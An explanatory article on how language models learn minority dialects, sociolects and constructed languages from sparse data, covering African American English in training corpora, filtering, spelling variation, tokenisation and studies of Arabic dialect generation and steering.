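# Dialects, sociolects and constructed registers in language models: learning minority varieties from sparse data

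## Dialects, sociolects and constructed registers, and how a language model learns them

Linguists call any distinct form of language a *variety*, whether it is English as a whole, the speech of one town, the slang of a trade or the prose of a contract. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text in which a few standard varieties dominate. These collections contain far less regional dialect and group slang, and hardly any text in some invented languages. People still ask models to write in all of these, and the resulting mistakes are useful evidence about how a model generalises from little data.

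### Kinds of variety

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define a variety as a population of texts that share some external circumstance: who produced them, in what situation, or in what period. Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are one example. Phone calls between friends are another, because the definition counts speech as text.

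The *standard variety* of a language is the form that schools teach and that dominates published text. A *dialect* belongs to a region or community and has its own words, sounds and grammar. *Saar-Voice* (2026) records that speakers of the Saarbrücken dialect call a potato *Grumbier* instead of the standard German *Kartoffel*. A *sociolect* belongs to a social group such as a class, a profession or an age group. Among Tamil speakers in India, the Brahmin Iyengar group has separate words for drinking water, water in general and water unfit to drink, while the Mudaliyar group uses *tanni* for all three.

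A *register* is a variety of language tied to a situation or purpose, so one person uses several. A lawyer who writes "the party of the first part" in a contract talks differently at home. Dialect and register vary independently, which the linguist Peter Trudgill illustrated with an invented sentence: "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys." Its grammar is non-standard, but its vocabulary comes from physical geography.

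A *cant* is a group's secret or exclusive slang. Louchébem, the cant of French butchers, keeps French grammar and disguises selected words, so that *fou* ("crazy") becomes *loufoque*. A *constructed language* is one that somebody designed. Esperanto, which L. L. Zamenhof published in 1887, is called "a posteriori" because it takes its words from European languages. Solresol, from 1827, is "a priori" because it builds its words from the notes of the musical scale. Some novelists invent only a slang, such as Nadsat, which teenagers speak in Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*.

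These categories overlap. Most of the English-language research concerns African American English (AAE), which many papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It counts as a dialect because it belongs to a community, but some linguists class it as a sociolect because it follows social lines across the whole United States. The border between "dialect" and "language" is just as unclear. Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages even though their speakers generally understand each other. People commonly call Chinese one language, though speakers of different varieties often can't understand each other.

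Linguists agree that non-standard varieties have rules as strict as those of the standard. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called African American English (AAE) "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The society was responding to a public dispute over a Californian school board that had recognised AAE as its pupils' language. The linguist John Rickford's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* shows that AAE speakers drop final consonants according to a rule, not out of carelessness. They may drop the last consonant of "test" and of "hand", but not of "pant". The rule allows the drop only when the two final consonants are both voiced (the vocal cords vibrate, as in *nd*) or both voiceless (as in *st*). In "pant", the *n* is voiced and the *t* is not.

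A standard language develops in the same way as other varieties. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) describes varieties as the result of people adjusting their speech to those they talk with most. A couple develops private expressions, a region develops a dialect, and a state-wide community that adjusts toward one norm develops a standard.

### Words, spelling and grammar

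In writing, varieties differ in three layers. (They differ in sound too, but a model that reads text meets sound only through spelling.)

Vocabulary is the easiest layer to see, but a familiar word can have an unfamiliar meaning. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists "ashy", for the whitish look of skin in cold and wind, and "kitchen", for the hair at the nape of the neck. A reader who knows only the standard variety will notice "ashy" but may take "kitchen" to mean the room.

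Spelling is less settled. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, had to search tweets for "b" as well as "be", and for "dne" as well as "done", to find the AAE constructions they wanted. Luxembourgish has an official spelling, last revised in 2019, but schools do not teach it systematically, and as Lutgen and colleagues explain, people write the language in many ways. This variation affects testing as well as learning, because any score that compares a model's output letter by letter with a single reference text will penalize some good answers.

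The third layer is grammar. "I don't never have no problems" contains only standard words in standard spelling, but it is AAE because several negative words together express one negation. Some phrases show all the differences at once. "A nice surprise" is *eine schöne Überraschung* in standard German and *e scheeni Iwwerraschung* in Saarbrücken, where the spelling follows local vowels and the article has shrunk to a general form *e*. A cant like louchébem changes words but not grammar. A model can therefore do well on one layer and badly on another, most obviously when it puts dialect words into standard grammar.

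### Features that come and go

A *dialect feature* is any word, spelling or construction that marks a variety. Some features may be categorical, meaning that speakers use them wherever the grammar allows. In *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement*, Terry, Thomas and colleagues (2022) cite influential analyses according to which African American English has no verbal *-s*, so "Mary drinks coffee" is ungrammatical in it.

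Most of the relevant features are variable. Rickford doubted that anyone could find a speaker who always uses every feature of AAE. The features are more common among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among adolescents than the middle-aged, and in street conversation than in sermons. A text that uses a feature everywhere it could occur is therefore closer to a caricature than to authentic AAE.

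Sociolinguists who count variable features prefer to divide the number of times a feature occurs by the number of times it could have occurred. Studies of language models often use a cruder *feature rate*, such as occurrences per 10,000 sentences, because it is easy to compute automatically. This rate combines how often the writer had occasion to use the feature with how often the writer then used it. A model that writes few sentences about habits will score low on a feature that expresses habits, even if it uses the feature correctly each time.

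### Habitual "be": meaning, rate and context

The most studied example is habitual "be". Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, give the AAE sentence "He be doing too much", which corresponds to standard "He is always doing too much". The verb never changes form to agree with its subject. eWAVE, a database of the grammar of varieties of English, records the feature in 18 of 77 varieties under the entry *Invariant be as habitual marker*. It is pervasive or obligatory in two of them and extremely rare in eight.

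Habitual "be" has a narrower meaning than outsiders tend to assume. In Rickford's examples, "He runnin" means that he is running now, while "He be runnin" means that he usually is. Standard English needs an adverb to make that distinction. *African American English/Uses of the habitual marker*, part of APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole grammar, includes a sentence that shows why "be" doesn't simply replace "is": "She be telling people she eight." The telling takes "be" because it happens repeatedly. Her age is not a recurring event, and the second clause has no verb. A writer who swapped every "is" for "be" would get "she be eight", which presents her age as something that happens regularly.

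Habitual "be" is well known but infrequent. Dunlap and McCoy counted about 30 cases per 10,000 sentences in interviews with AAE speakers. In *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) used a sample of AAE interviews in which 517 instances of "be" were habitual and 4,012 were not, or roughly one in nine. The habitual count includes a few related uses with other meanings, such as emphasis, so strictly habitual uses are slightly rarer still. A system that learns from AAE speech therefore gets relatively few examples of the habitual use, even though "be" itself is common.

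Previlon and colleagues found that the feature typically occurs between a pronoun and a verb in *-ing*, and after "don't", as in "She don't be working out". It seldom follows a modal verb such as "would" or "may", so the "be" in "It would be so much excitement" is the ordinary one.

A writer can get the meaning, rate or context of a dialect feature wrong while getting the other two right. "He be running right now" puts habitual "be" in a plausible context but gets the meaning wrong, because it describes a single run. A story with a correct habitual "be" in every sentence has the wrong rate. A writer might also match the overall human rate but use the feature only after "I", when AAE speakers also say "they be" and "people be". To catch this last kind of error, Dunlap and McCoy compared people and models on each of the ten subjects that people most often combine with a feature, separately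 from the overall rate. Neither measurement checks meaning, which a competent reader still has to judge.

### How a language model learns

A language model works by next-token prediction. It reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. To score a whole text, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes, one adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

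log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". A model that has learned a variety well predicts its texts better, and so gives them higher scores. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it and repeats. After the word "He", a typical model gives "is" a much higher probability than "be". If the preceding page is a conversation in AAE, a model that has learned the variety should raise the probability of "be", but only where a habitual meaning fits.

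*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of learning. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous corpus, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further with a smaller, targeted dataset, such as a few thousand sentences of one dialect. *In-context learning* leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts examples or explanations in the prompt, and the model uses them only when responding to that prompt.

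### Three routes to a new variety

The first route is pretraining. Grieve and colleagues argue that any language model is a model of whatever variety its corpus represents, even if nobody chose that variety and the corpus represents it badly. A general web corpus contains some dialect, so a model will learn some. How much it learns, and from what kind of writing, depends on what people have put online. A model that has learned a variety may still not use it, since post-training can steer it back towards the standard.

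The second is material in the prompt, such as a handful of sample sentences, a word list or a description of the grammar. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave models the name, a definition and an example of each of five AAE features, then asked whether the feature occurred in 100 interview excerpts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, reached an average F1 of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its findings that are true; 1 is perfect.) The study did not compare these prompts with a bare question, so we can't tell how much the model learned from the definitions and how much it already knew. Much of the work on prompts has the same problem. When a prompt brings out an existing ability, researchers call it *elicitation*, which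 is not evidence of learning from sparse data.

The third route is further training on text in the variety. Lutgen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on eight Luxembourgish classification tasks, using text close to the official spelling, text with many spelling variants, or both. Heavy variation hurt performance, and training on both kinds of text helped. These were BERT-type models, an older design that labels text but does not converse, so the result is better evidence about how models read a variety than about how they write it.

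De Timmerman and colleagues also tested a BERT classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same collection of interviews. It scored 0.73, below Gemini with reasoning but above Gemini without it (0.62). Fine-tuning on the right corpus evidently did not make up for all of the larger model's advantages. But the systems differ in too many ways to show whether fine-tuning a smaller model or using a larger one is better, and the large models date from April 2025, well behind the frontier at the time of the study in November 2026.

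### Why minority varieties test generalisation

Testing whether a language model generalises requires a task that cannot have appeared very often in its training data. Such tasks are hard to find in standard English but easier to find in minority varieties, which have so little data. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) reports that surveys of the field list data scarcity as a major limitation, and even AAE, which has many speakers, had no public corpus of recorded speech until 2018. Many dialects are also mainly spoken and rarely appear in print.

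The dialect is also similar to the dominant standard variety. *Social Dialects*, a statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, notes that most features of English are common to all its varieties. A model that ignored the dialect and wrote standard English would therefore get most of each sentence right. Its errors would be in the small, systematic differences, where a researcher can count them and examine whether the model has learned a rule, memorised some phrases or fallen back on the standard.

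Finally, a natural variety has native speakers who can judge the output, including things no feature counter can detect. Rickford asked 25 Black and 25 white Americans whether the woman in "She bin married", with stress on "bin", was still married. The stressed form means that she married long ago and is still married, and 23 of the Black listeners got this right, compared with 8 of the white listeners. Ordinary spelling does not mark that stress, so a model that learns from text has to work out the meaning from context. But good judges can be hard to find. De Timmerman and colleagues had no AAE-speaking annotators and relied on one trained linguist, and *Saar-Voice* notes that most dialect speakers do not read dialect text very well. Constructed languages avoid some of this difficulty, since their designers can state the rules exactly.

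## How much minority-variety text is in the training data

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. But the addresses aren't labeled by dialect, so finding out how much of that English is African American English (AAE) requires examining the documents themselves.

### Counting AAE in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 mostly English corpora that researchers can download, including C4 (used to train the T5 models), The Pile (GPT-Neo) and Dolma (the first OLMo). Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI and Meta have not released the corpora behind GPT-4o and Llama 3, so outsiders can't repeat the count for those models. They can't repeat it for the frontier models of 2026 either.

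The team identified AAE with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor developed from tweets in 2016. It estimates how closely a text's language matches that of several demographic groups. A document counted as AAE if the African American category was the most probable. The team searched eight corpora in full and took 250-gigabyte samples from the four largest.

In the RedPajama corpus, the classifier picked out 63,189 of 968 million documents, or 0.007%. The share was even lower in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only educational pages: 15,907 of 1.8 billion documents, or 0.0009%. RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, had the highest share at 0.18%. (The raw counts for that sample work out nearer 0.4%, which is still tiny.)

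These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, so the team recruited three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics to read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had found in C4. They saw AAE features in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. The classifier was least reliable at these high probabilities, apparently because many of the pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Weighting each probability band by its size suggests that about 42% of all the texts the classifier found in C4 contained AAE.

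The classifier also misses some AAE. It does not count a long standard English news article as an AAE document if the article quotes only a few sentences of AAE, and nobody has measured how much AAE such pages contain. The published shares are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### What the filters remove

Corpus builders throw away most of what they crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes some typical filters. One scores each page for how English it looks and drops pages below a threshold. Another drops pages with fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the", "and" and "be". Applying the remaining rules of RefinedWeb, a well-known filtering recipe, leaves 13% of the data.

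C4 also uses a block list, which removes any page containing a listed word. Deas and colleagues had access to versions of C4 with and without it. The list cut the number of AAE-labelled documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole lost about 8%. The missing "is" in sentences like "he running" was the most frequently detected AAE feature before the list was applied, but it was far less prominent in the documents that remained.

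The team then tested 16 automatic filters that model developers use to screen text for language, toxicity or quality. Many of the quality filters are small classifiers trained to score text higher if it resembles an approved source, such as Wikipedia. Others use a language model to rate each page. The team took 235,490 AAE-labelled documents from RedPajama-v2, sampled an equal number in what they call White Mainstream English (roughly, standard American English), and compared the average scores. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to discard the AAE documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their standard for good text.

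This result is weaker than it looks. The test used documents that the classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAE, but the human readers found AAE in less than a third of such documents in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" pages were keyword lists, which a quality filter ought to discard. The block-list figures have the same problem, although the change in grammar suggests that the block list removed real AAE too.

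A further test used interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics, all of known origin. Eleven of the filters favoured the transcripts over the other two, and twelve favoured tweets over lyrics. The filters therefore tend to favour natural speech over the other texts, but websites rarely publish transcripts of it. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filtering.

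Dialects of other languages can be excluded even earlier. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) note in *Versteasch du mi?* that builders often deliberately leave non-standard varieties out of web collections. Software also tends to catalogue languages by their official ISO codes. Bavarian has a code, but the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, which about 300,000 people speak every day, are usually grouped into broader categories, which makes it hard to check how much of them a corpus contains.

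Model builders could filter training data less strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested looser filters and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. Its experiments covered low-quality text in general, so they don't show how much dialect text a looser filter would let in or how much a model would gain from it.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and, as in RedPajama, 0.007% of them are in AAE. If each of those 70,000 documents has 50 sentences, the corpus contains 3.5 million sentences of AAE. At the interview rate of about 30 per 10,000 sentences, habitual "be" would occur about 10,500 times.

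The result depends heavily on the corpus. The same assumptions give the following numbers for other shares that Deas and colleagues reported:

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE | Estimated cases of habitual "be" per billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 270,000 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 180,000 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 105,000 |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | 45,000 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 10,500 |
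| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 1,350 |

Even 10,500 examples would be plenty for a person. A child who heard the construction ten times a day would take almost three years to hear that many. But the child would hear it from people who mostly talk that way, while the model's examples are mixed with about 14,000 times as much other text, nearly all of which expresses habits in the standard way.

### When scarce data is also wrong data

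The estimate assumes that AAE documents contain AAE as its speakers use it, but many don't. Deas and colleagues checked the documents against a list of popular websites and could match only 5% of them. Most of those came from entertainment sites, whose content includes lyrics, and the next largest share came from technology sites, such as social media and forums.

About 12% of the AAE-labelled documents in C4 shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics. Eight tokens are only about six words, so some matches may be coincidences. But the method misses lyrics with altered spelling or censored words, and the researchers regard the figure as a lower bound. Lyrics are a real register of AAE, but the training text doesn't label them as lyrics, so a model may treat the language of performance as everyday speech.

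Other documents imitate AAE. The three readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these didn't look human-written. The rest included companies advertising in borrowed slang ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum users exaggerating the dialect. Readers in an earlier study by the same group had doubts about 21% of texts that people really had written in AAE, so the three readers probably misjudged some of the 51%. The classifier also picked up text in Hawaiian Creole, a different variety that shares some spellings with AAE, such as "dat".

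If these proportions held for RedPajama, only about 4,400 of its 10,500 cases of habitual "be" would be in documents that really contain AAE, and about 2,200 would be in documents plausibly written by native speakers. The imitations would still be in the training data, and the model would learn an exaggerated version of the dialect from them.

The readers also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. These are the least reliable numbers in the study, because the readers' agreement was no better than chance on stereotypes and only slightly better on appropriateness.

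In a small language, one person can distort the main source of text. In August 2020 a Reddit user drew attention to the Scots Wikipedia, much of which was written by an American teenager who could not speak Scots. According to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), the teenager had started around 2008, and members of the Scots community had long complained that something was wrong. The Spectator's *Scots* (2020) put the teenager's share at between a fifth and a half of 60,000 entries. One of the entries begins, "The Roman Catholic Kirk is the lairgest Christian denomination in aw the warld". Apart from *Kirk*, this is standard English with some words respelled. A model trained on thousands of such pages could easily learn to write Scots by respelling English. Correcting the website would not help a model whose developers had already downloaded the pages.

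Machine translation lets people produce such pages much faster. Eurac Research's *Greenland* cites a 2025 report that non-speakers had filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations containing grammatical errors and meaningless words. By September 2025, Wikipedia volunteers were discussing whether to close that edition. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) studied the deployment of translation tools across more than 100 Wikipedia language communities.

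Newer tools have brought different errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that by March 2026, editors had restricted a number of paid contributors after finding that their AI translations swapped sources or added unsupported sentences. Readers can check these factual errors against the original article, but bad grammar in a small language is harder to catch because few editors know the language. If the faulty text stays online, developers may collect it as training data for the next translation tool, which will then repeat the errors.

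None of these reports traces a particular model's output back to a bad page. But the risk is greater than in English, where a few thousand bad pages would be a tiny fraction of billions.

### One word, many spellings

Text in an unstandardised variety is scarcer than a word count suggests, because writers spell the same word in different ways. *Saar-Voice* lists *gebbd*, *gebd*, *gäbd*, *gebbt* and *gäbt* as spellings of one verb form in the Saarbrücken phrase for "there is". The word for "newspaper" can be spelled *Zeidung*, *Tseidung* or *Dsaidung*. Some speakers also add accents that standard German doesn't use, as in *dò* for "there", which others write *do* or *doo*.

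*Make Every Letter Count* (2025) measured spelling variation in Bavarian. For each of about 10,000 German dictionary words, a program collected the ten most similar words from the Bavarian Wikipedia, and native speakers marked which of them were translations. Words with at least one direct translation had 2.61 Bavarian spellings on average. The real number is probably higher, since the search covered only one website and returned at most ten candidates per word. If a Bavarian word occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, split evenly among 2.61 spellings, each spelling appears fewer than 400 times, and the model also has to learn that they are the same word.

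Some of this variation is regional. Some articles in dialect Wikipedias carry a label for a more specific local dialect, and *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024) used these labels. A corpus labelled as one dialect may therefore be a mixture of several.

### More pieces per word

Before a model reads a text, a program called a *tokeniser* cuts it into tokens. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) explains byte-pair encoding, the method most current models use. It starts with single bytes, which for plain English text are single letters. It then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample corpus into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o's has about 200,000.

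Common standard words usually end up as single tokens, while rarer spellings are split into several. "Doing" may be one token while "doin" becomes "do" and "in". The model must then learn that this "in" is an ending and not the preposition. A spelling missing from the sample corpus cannot get its own token, however common the word is in speech.

Platzgummer and colleagues warn that a tokeniser may break a single dialect word into five or six pieces. They argue that this splitting harms speakers of non-standard varieties. Providers often charge per token, so the same message costs more in dialect. It also takes up more of the limited text a model can consider at once. And small fragments carry little meaning, which should make the text harder to process.

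For AAE, the measured difference is much smaller. Yang (2026, *The Dialect Tax*) ran seven tokenisers, including those of GPT-5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on AAE tweets and human-written standard English versions of the same tweets. On average, AAE needed 0.07 more tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives a baseline of about 1.3 tokens per English word for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the increase is around 5%. Czech and Polish need between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens per word. AAE shares most of its spellings with standard English, and the increase is probably larger for a variety with its own spelling throughout, such as South Tyrolean German.

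The relationship between splitting and performance varies by task. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, compared how many tokens different varieties need for the same content with how well three small models handled them. Two of the models were worse at finding answers to questions in a passage when the variety was split more. In dialect identification, the two best-performing models did better with more splitting, perhaps because a fragment can be a useful clue even if the model hasn't learned its meaning. These are correlations across languages that also differ in script and in the amount of available text, so splitting may not be the cause.

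Yang tested the cause more directly by splitting all input to nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters into single letters. This should have narrowed the accuracy gap between reasoning problems in AAE and the same problems in standard English if the gap came from how the tokeniser splits dialect words. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. The models had still learned their weights with the ordinary tokeniser, so the test shows only that changing the tokeniser after training is not enough to close the gap.

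The difference is already present in next-token prediction, before any post-training. In the base versions of the same nine models, Yang found that AAE text was harder to predict than standard English by an average of 0.56 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of surprise based on the natural logarithm.) The models therefore typically gave the correct next token a little over half the probability in AAE that they gave it in standard English. Part of this gap may exist because the standard versions come from popular benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training.

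Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's weights if the model trained on it. The changes from the AAE and standard versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, whereas those from two unrelated problems in standard English averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect as rewriting it in AAE. Yang did not train any models, so these results describe single steps, not what a model ends up learning. Still, they give reason to doubt that a huge supply of standard text can make up for a shortage of dialect.

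## Why models understand a dialect but answer in the standard variety

A model that answers a dialect message in the standard variety may have learned the dialect but still give standard words a higher probability whenever it replies. Researchers often call this strong default *reluctance*, a metaphor that implies nothing about what a model wants. Another possible explanation is that the model can't write the dialect because its training data contained too little of it.

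Much of the evidence comes from Arabic. Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and later learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which dominates formal writing. The dialects can differ greatly from MSA and from each other. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) translates "I want to tell you something very good" into MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian, and the three versions have no words in common. One member of the team wrote to ChatGPT in Egyptian Arabic and needed 14 turns to get a reply in Egyptian.

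### What each explanation predicts

If a model can't write a dialect, its *base model* (the version before post-training) shouldn't be able to either. Asking the model to "answer in Moroccan Arabic" should change little, or only add a few dialect words to standard sentences. A few-shot prompt should also help only a little, because five short examples cover little of a dialect's vocabulary and grammar.

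If the model can write the dialect but defaults to the standard, the base model may well continue a dialect text in dialect, with the default appearing only in post-training. An explicit request or a few examples should then often be enough to switch the output, since the examples only have to make the dialect more probable, not teach it.

Success on any of these tests is better evidence than failure. If fluent dialect appears after a short request, the model must have learned it earlier. If it doesn't appear, the model may not have learned the dialect, or it may have failed to follow the instruction, which is common in base models. Both explanations can apply to the same model, for example if it knows Egyptian Arabic well and Sudanese Arabic hardly at all.

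### How AL-QASIDA scores a reply

Robinson and colleagues wanted a score that penalises a reply in MSA as well as a reply in the wrong dialect. Their score, ADI2, multiplies the outputs of two classifiers:

ADI2 = dialectness × probability of the right country's dialect

Dialectness runs from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal text, whichever dialect it is. Suppose a user asks for Syrian Arabic and the reply has a dialectness of 0.8, but the second classifier gives only a 0.3 probability that it is Syrian. The score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A reply in pure MSA scores 0 regardless of the second classifier's probability.

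A reply that scores 0.24 may still be in the right dialect, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences. The classifier may have split its probability between Syria and Palestine because the reply is good Arabic in both. The team therefore also computed a regional score, which adds up the probabilities for all the countries in a region. If the classifier gave Palestine 0.5, the regional score would be at least 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.64. So low ADI2 scores exaggerate how often models write the wrong dialect, especially where several countries have similar dialects.

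The study covered the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. The nine models were Cohere's Command R and Command R+, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the base models of all three, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two models specialised in Arabic, AceGPT and SILMA. One test used prompts entirely in dialect, which the team made by inserting travel phrases, wiki sentences, tweets and song lyrics into instructions that native speakers had translated. The other used English prompts that asked for a reply in a particular dialect.

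### What the nine models did

Almost all scores on the dialect prompts were below 0.5. Scores on the English requests were lower, and only GPT-4o scored above 0.13 on them, in just half of the dialects.

Most of the failed replies were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) rather than in another dialect. Dialectness had a correlation of 0.91 with the full score on dialect prompts and 0.99 on English requests. Some of that correlation is automatic, since the full score is dialectness multiplied by a second number. But the researchers also read the replies and found that the models wrote pure MSA by default and occasionally switched to dialect, with no obvious trigger in the prompt. A more dialectal prompt made a dialectal reply only slightly more likely.

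The base models of Command R and Command R+ scored higher on dialect prompts than the post-trained versions, as the reluctance explanation predicts. Llama 3.1 did not fit this pattern, since its base and post-trained versions were both among the best. Post-training therefore doesn't always suppress dialect, and its effect probably depends on what a developer includes in it. Base models also tend to repeat their prompts, so some of their dialect output is copied. Robinson and colleagues removed such copies before computing ADI2, but they say repetition partly explains the good dialect ratings that people gave the Command R+ base model. The base models failed the English requests completely, but this is weak evidence about their knowledge of the dialects because base models follow instructions badly.

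The few-shot results are harder to explain by an inability to write dialect. When the researchers gave Command R+ five example prompts with dialect answers, its score rose in every comparison, for both kinds of prompt and all genres of text. Five examples could not have taught it the words it then used.

Three native speakers, two of Egyptian and one of Syrian Arabic, also rated replies to 50 prompts per model. They found that GPT-4o and the post-trained Command R+ wrote fluent Arabic and did what the user asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. Their fluency ratings did not fall significantly as replies became more dialectal. With so few raters and prompts, the study could have missed a small drop, but a model that could barely write Egyptian would have shown a large one.

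The translation results are less clear. The models translated better from dialect into English than the reverse. The paper treats this as evidence that they understand dialect better than they write it, but they are strongest in English, so they would probably show some such difference for any other language. Translation between dialect and MSA was poor in both directions, often no better than leaving the original text unchanged. A preference for MSA can't explain the poor translations into MSA. The models often seem to have understood a dialect sentence without knowing well how it differs from the standard.

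### Arabic tests since 2024

Newer models do much better when someone asks for a dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) introduced 3,471 short conversations about everyday customs in 13 Arab countries, each in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in the local dialect. In the first task, models chose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 was right 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 94.2% and 93.9% of the time, so neither had a meaningful gap in understanding.

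The models also had to translate the conversations from MSA into a named dialect. GPT-5's translations had an average dialectness of 0.61, the same as the native speakers' versions, and Gemini's had 0.67. But when the models had to continue a conversation in a given country's dialect, an automatic language identifier recognised the right dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's. Some of this shortfall comes from the identifier's errors, since it recognised only 72% to 76% of the same models' MSA replies as MSA. Still, the main difficulty for these two models now seems to be writing the right dialect rather than writing in dialect at all.

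The study also used GPT-5 to grade the translations. GPT-5 gave its own translations 4.5 out of 5 and the native speakers' 3.9, which is a good reason not to rely on its grades for dialect quality.

Hala-9B, a small Arabic-specialised model, is an extreme case of the older problem. It chose the right reply in 73% of the dialect conversations, compared with 78% in MSA. Yet when explicitly asked to translate into dialect, it wrote almost pure MSA, with an average dialectness of 0.06. The test can't distinguish a very strong default to MSA from an inability to write dialect.

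One way to find out is to intervene inside the model. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, did this with two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM (7 billion parameters) and Fanar (9 billion). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers ran pairs of sentences with the same meaning through the models, one in dialect and one in MSA, and averaged the differences:

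steering vector = average of (dialect activations − MSA activations)

They then added a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations while the model generated the first 30 tokens of a reply, leaving the weights unchanged. A single vector can't contain a dialect's vocabulary, so any dialect words in the reply must have come from what the model had already learned.

The table gives ADI2 scores for prompts written in the dialect. The models received the prompt alone, with an explicit request for the dialect, or with steering.

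| Dialect | ALLaM, prompt alone | ALLaM, request | ALLaM, steering | Fanar, prompt alone | Fanar, request | Fanar, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Moroccan | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Syrian | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Saudi | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Fanar almost never answered an Egyptian prompt in Egyptian, but asking it to use the dialect or applying a steering vector raised its score from 0.02 to 0.38. This is strong evidence that Fanar can write Egyptian but doesn't by default. ALLaM needed even less intervention. Steering only the first 10 to 20 tokens worked about as well as steering the whole reply, because ALLaM continued in dialect once it had started.

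ALLaM's low Saudi scores partly reflect confusion between neighbouring dialects, since an explicit request raised its regional score to 0.39. Fanar's regional score stayed below 0.08 with every method the researchers tried. Fanar may have learned very little Gulf Arabic, although the steering vectors for some of the weaker dialects were also built from less text.

Human raters found steered replies more authentic than unsteered ones for both models in all four dialects. But they judged Fanar's steered Moroccan less fluent and coherent than its usual output. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not detect this decline. A model may therefore have learned enough of a dialect to produce it when steered, but not enough to write it well.

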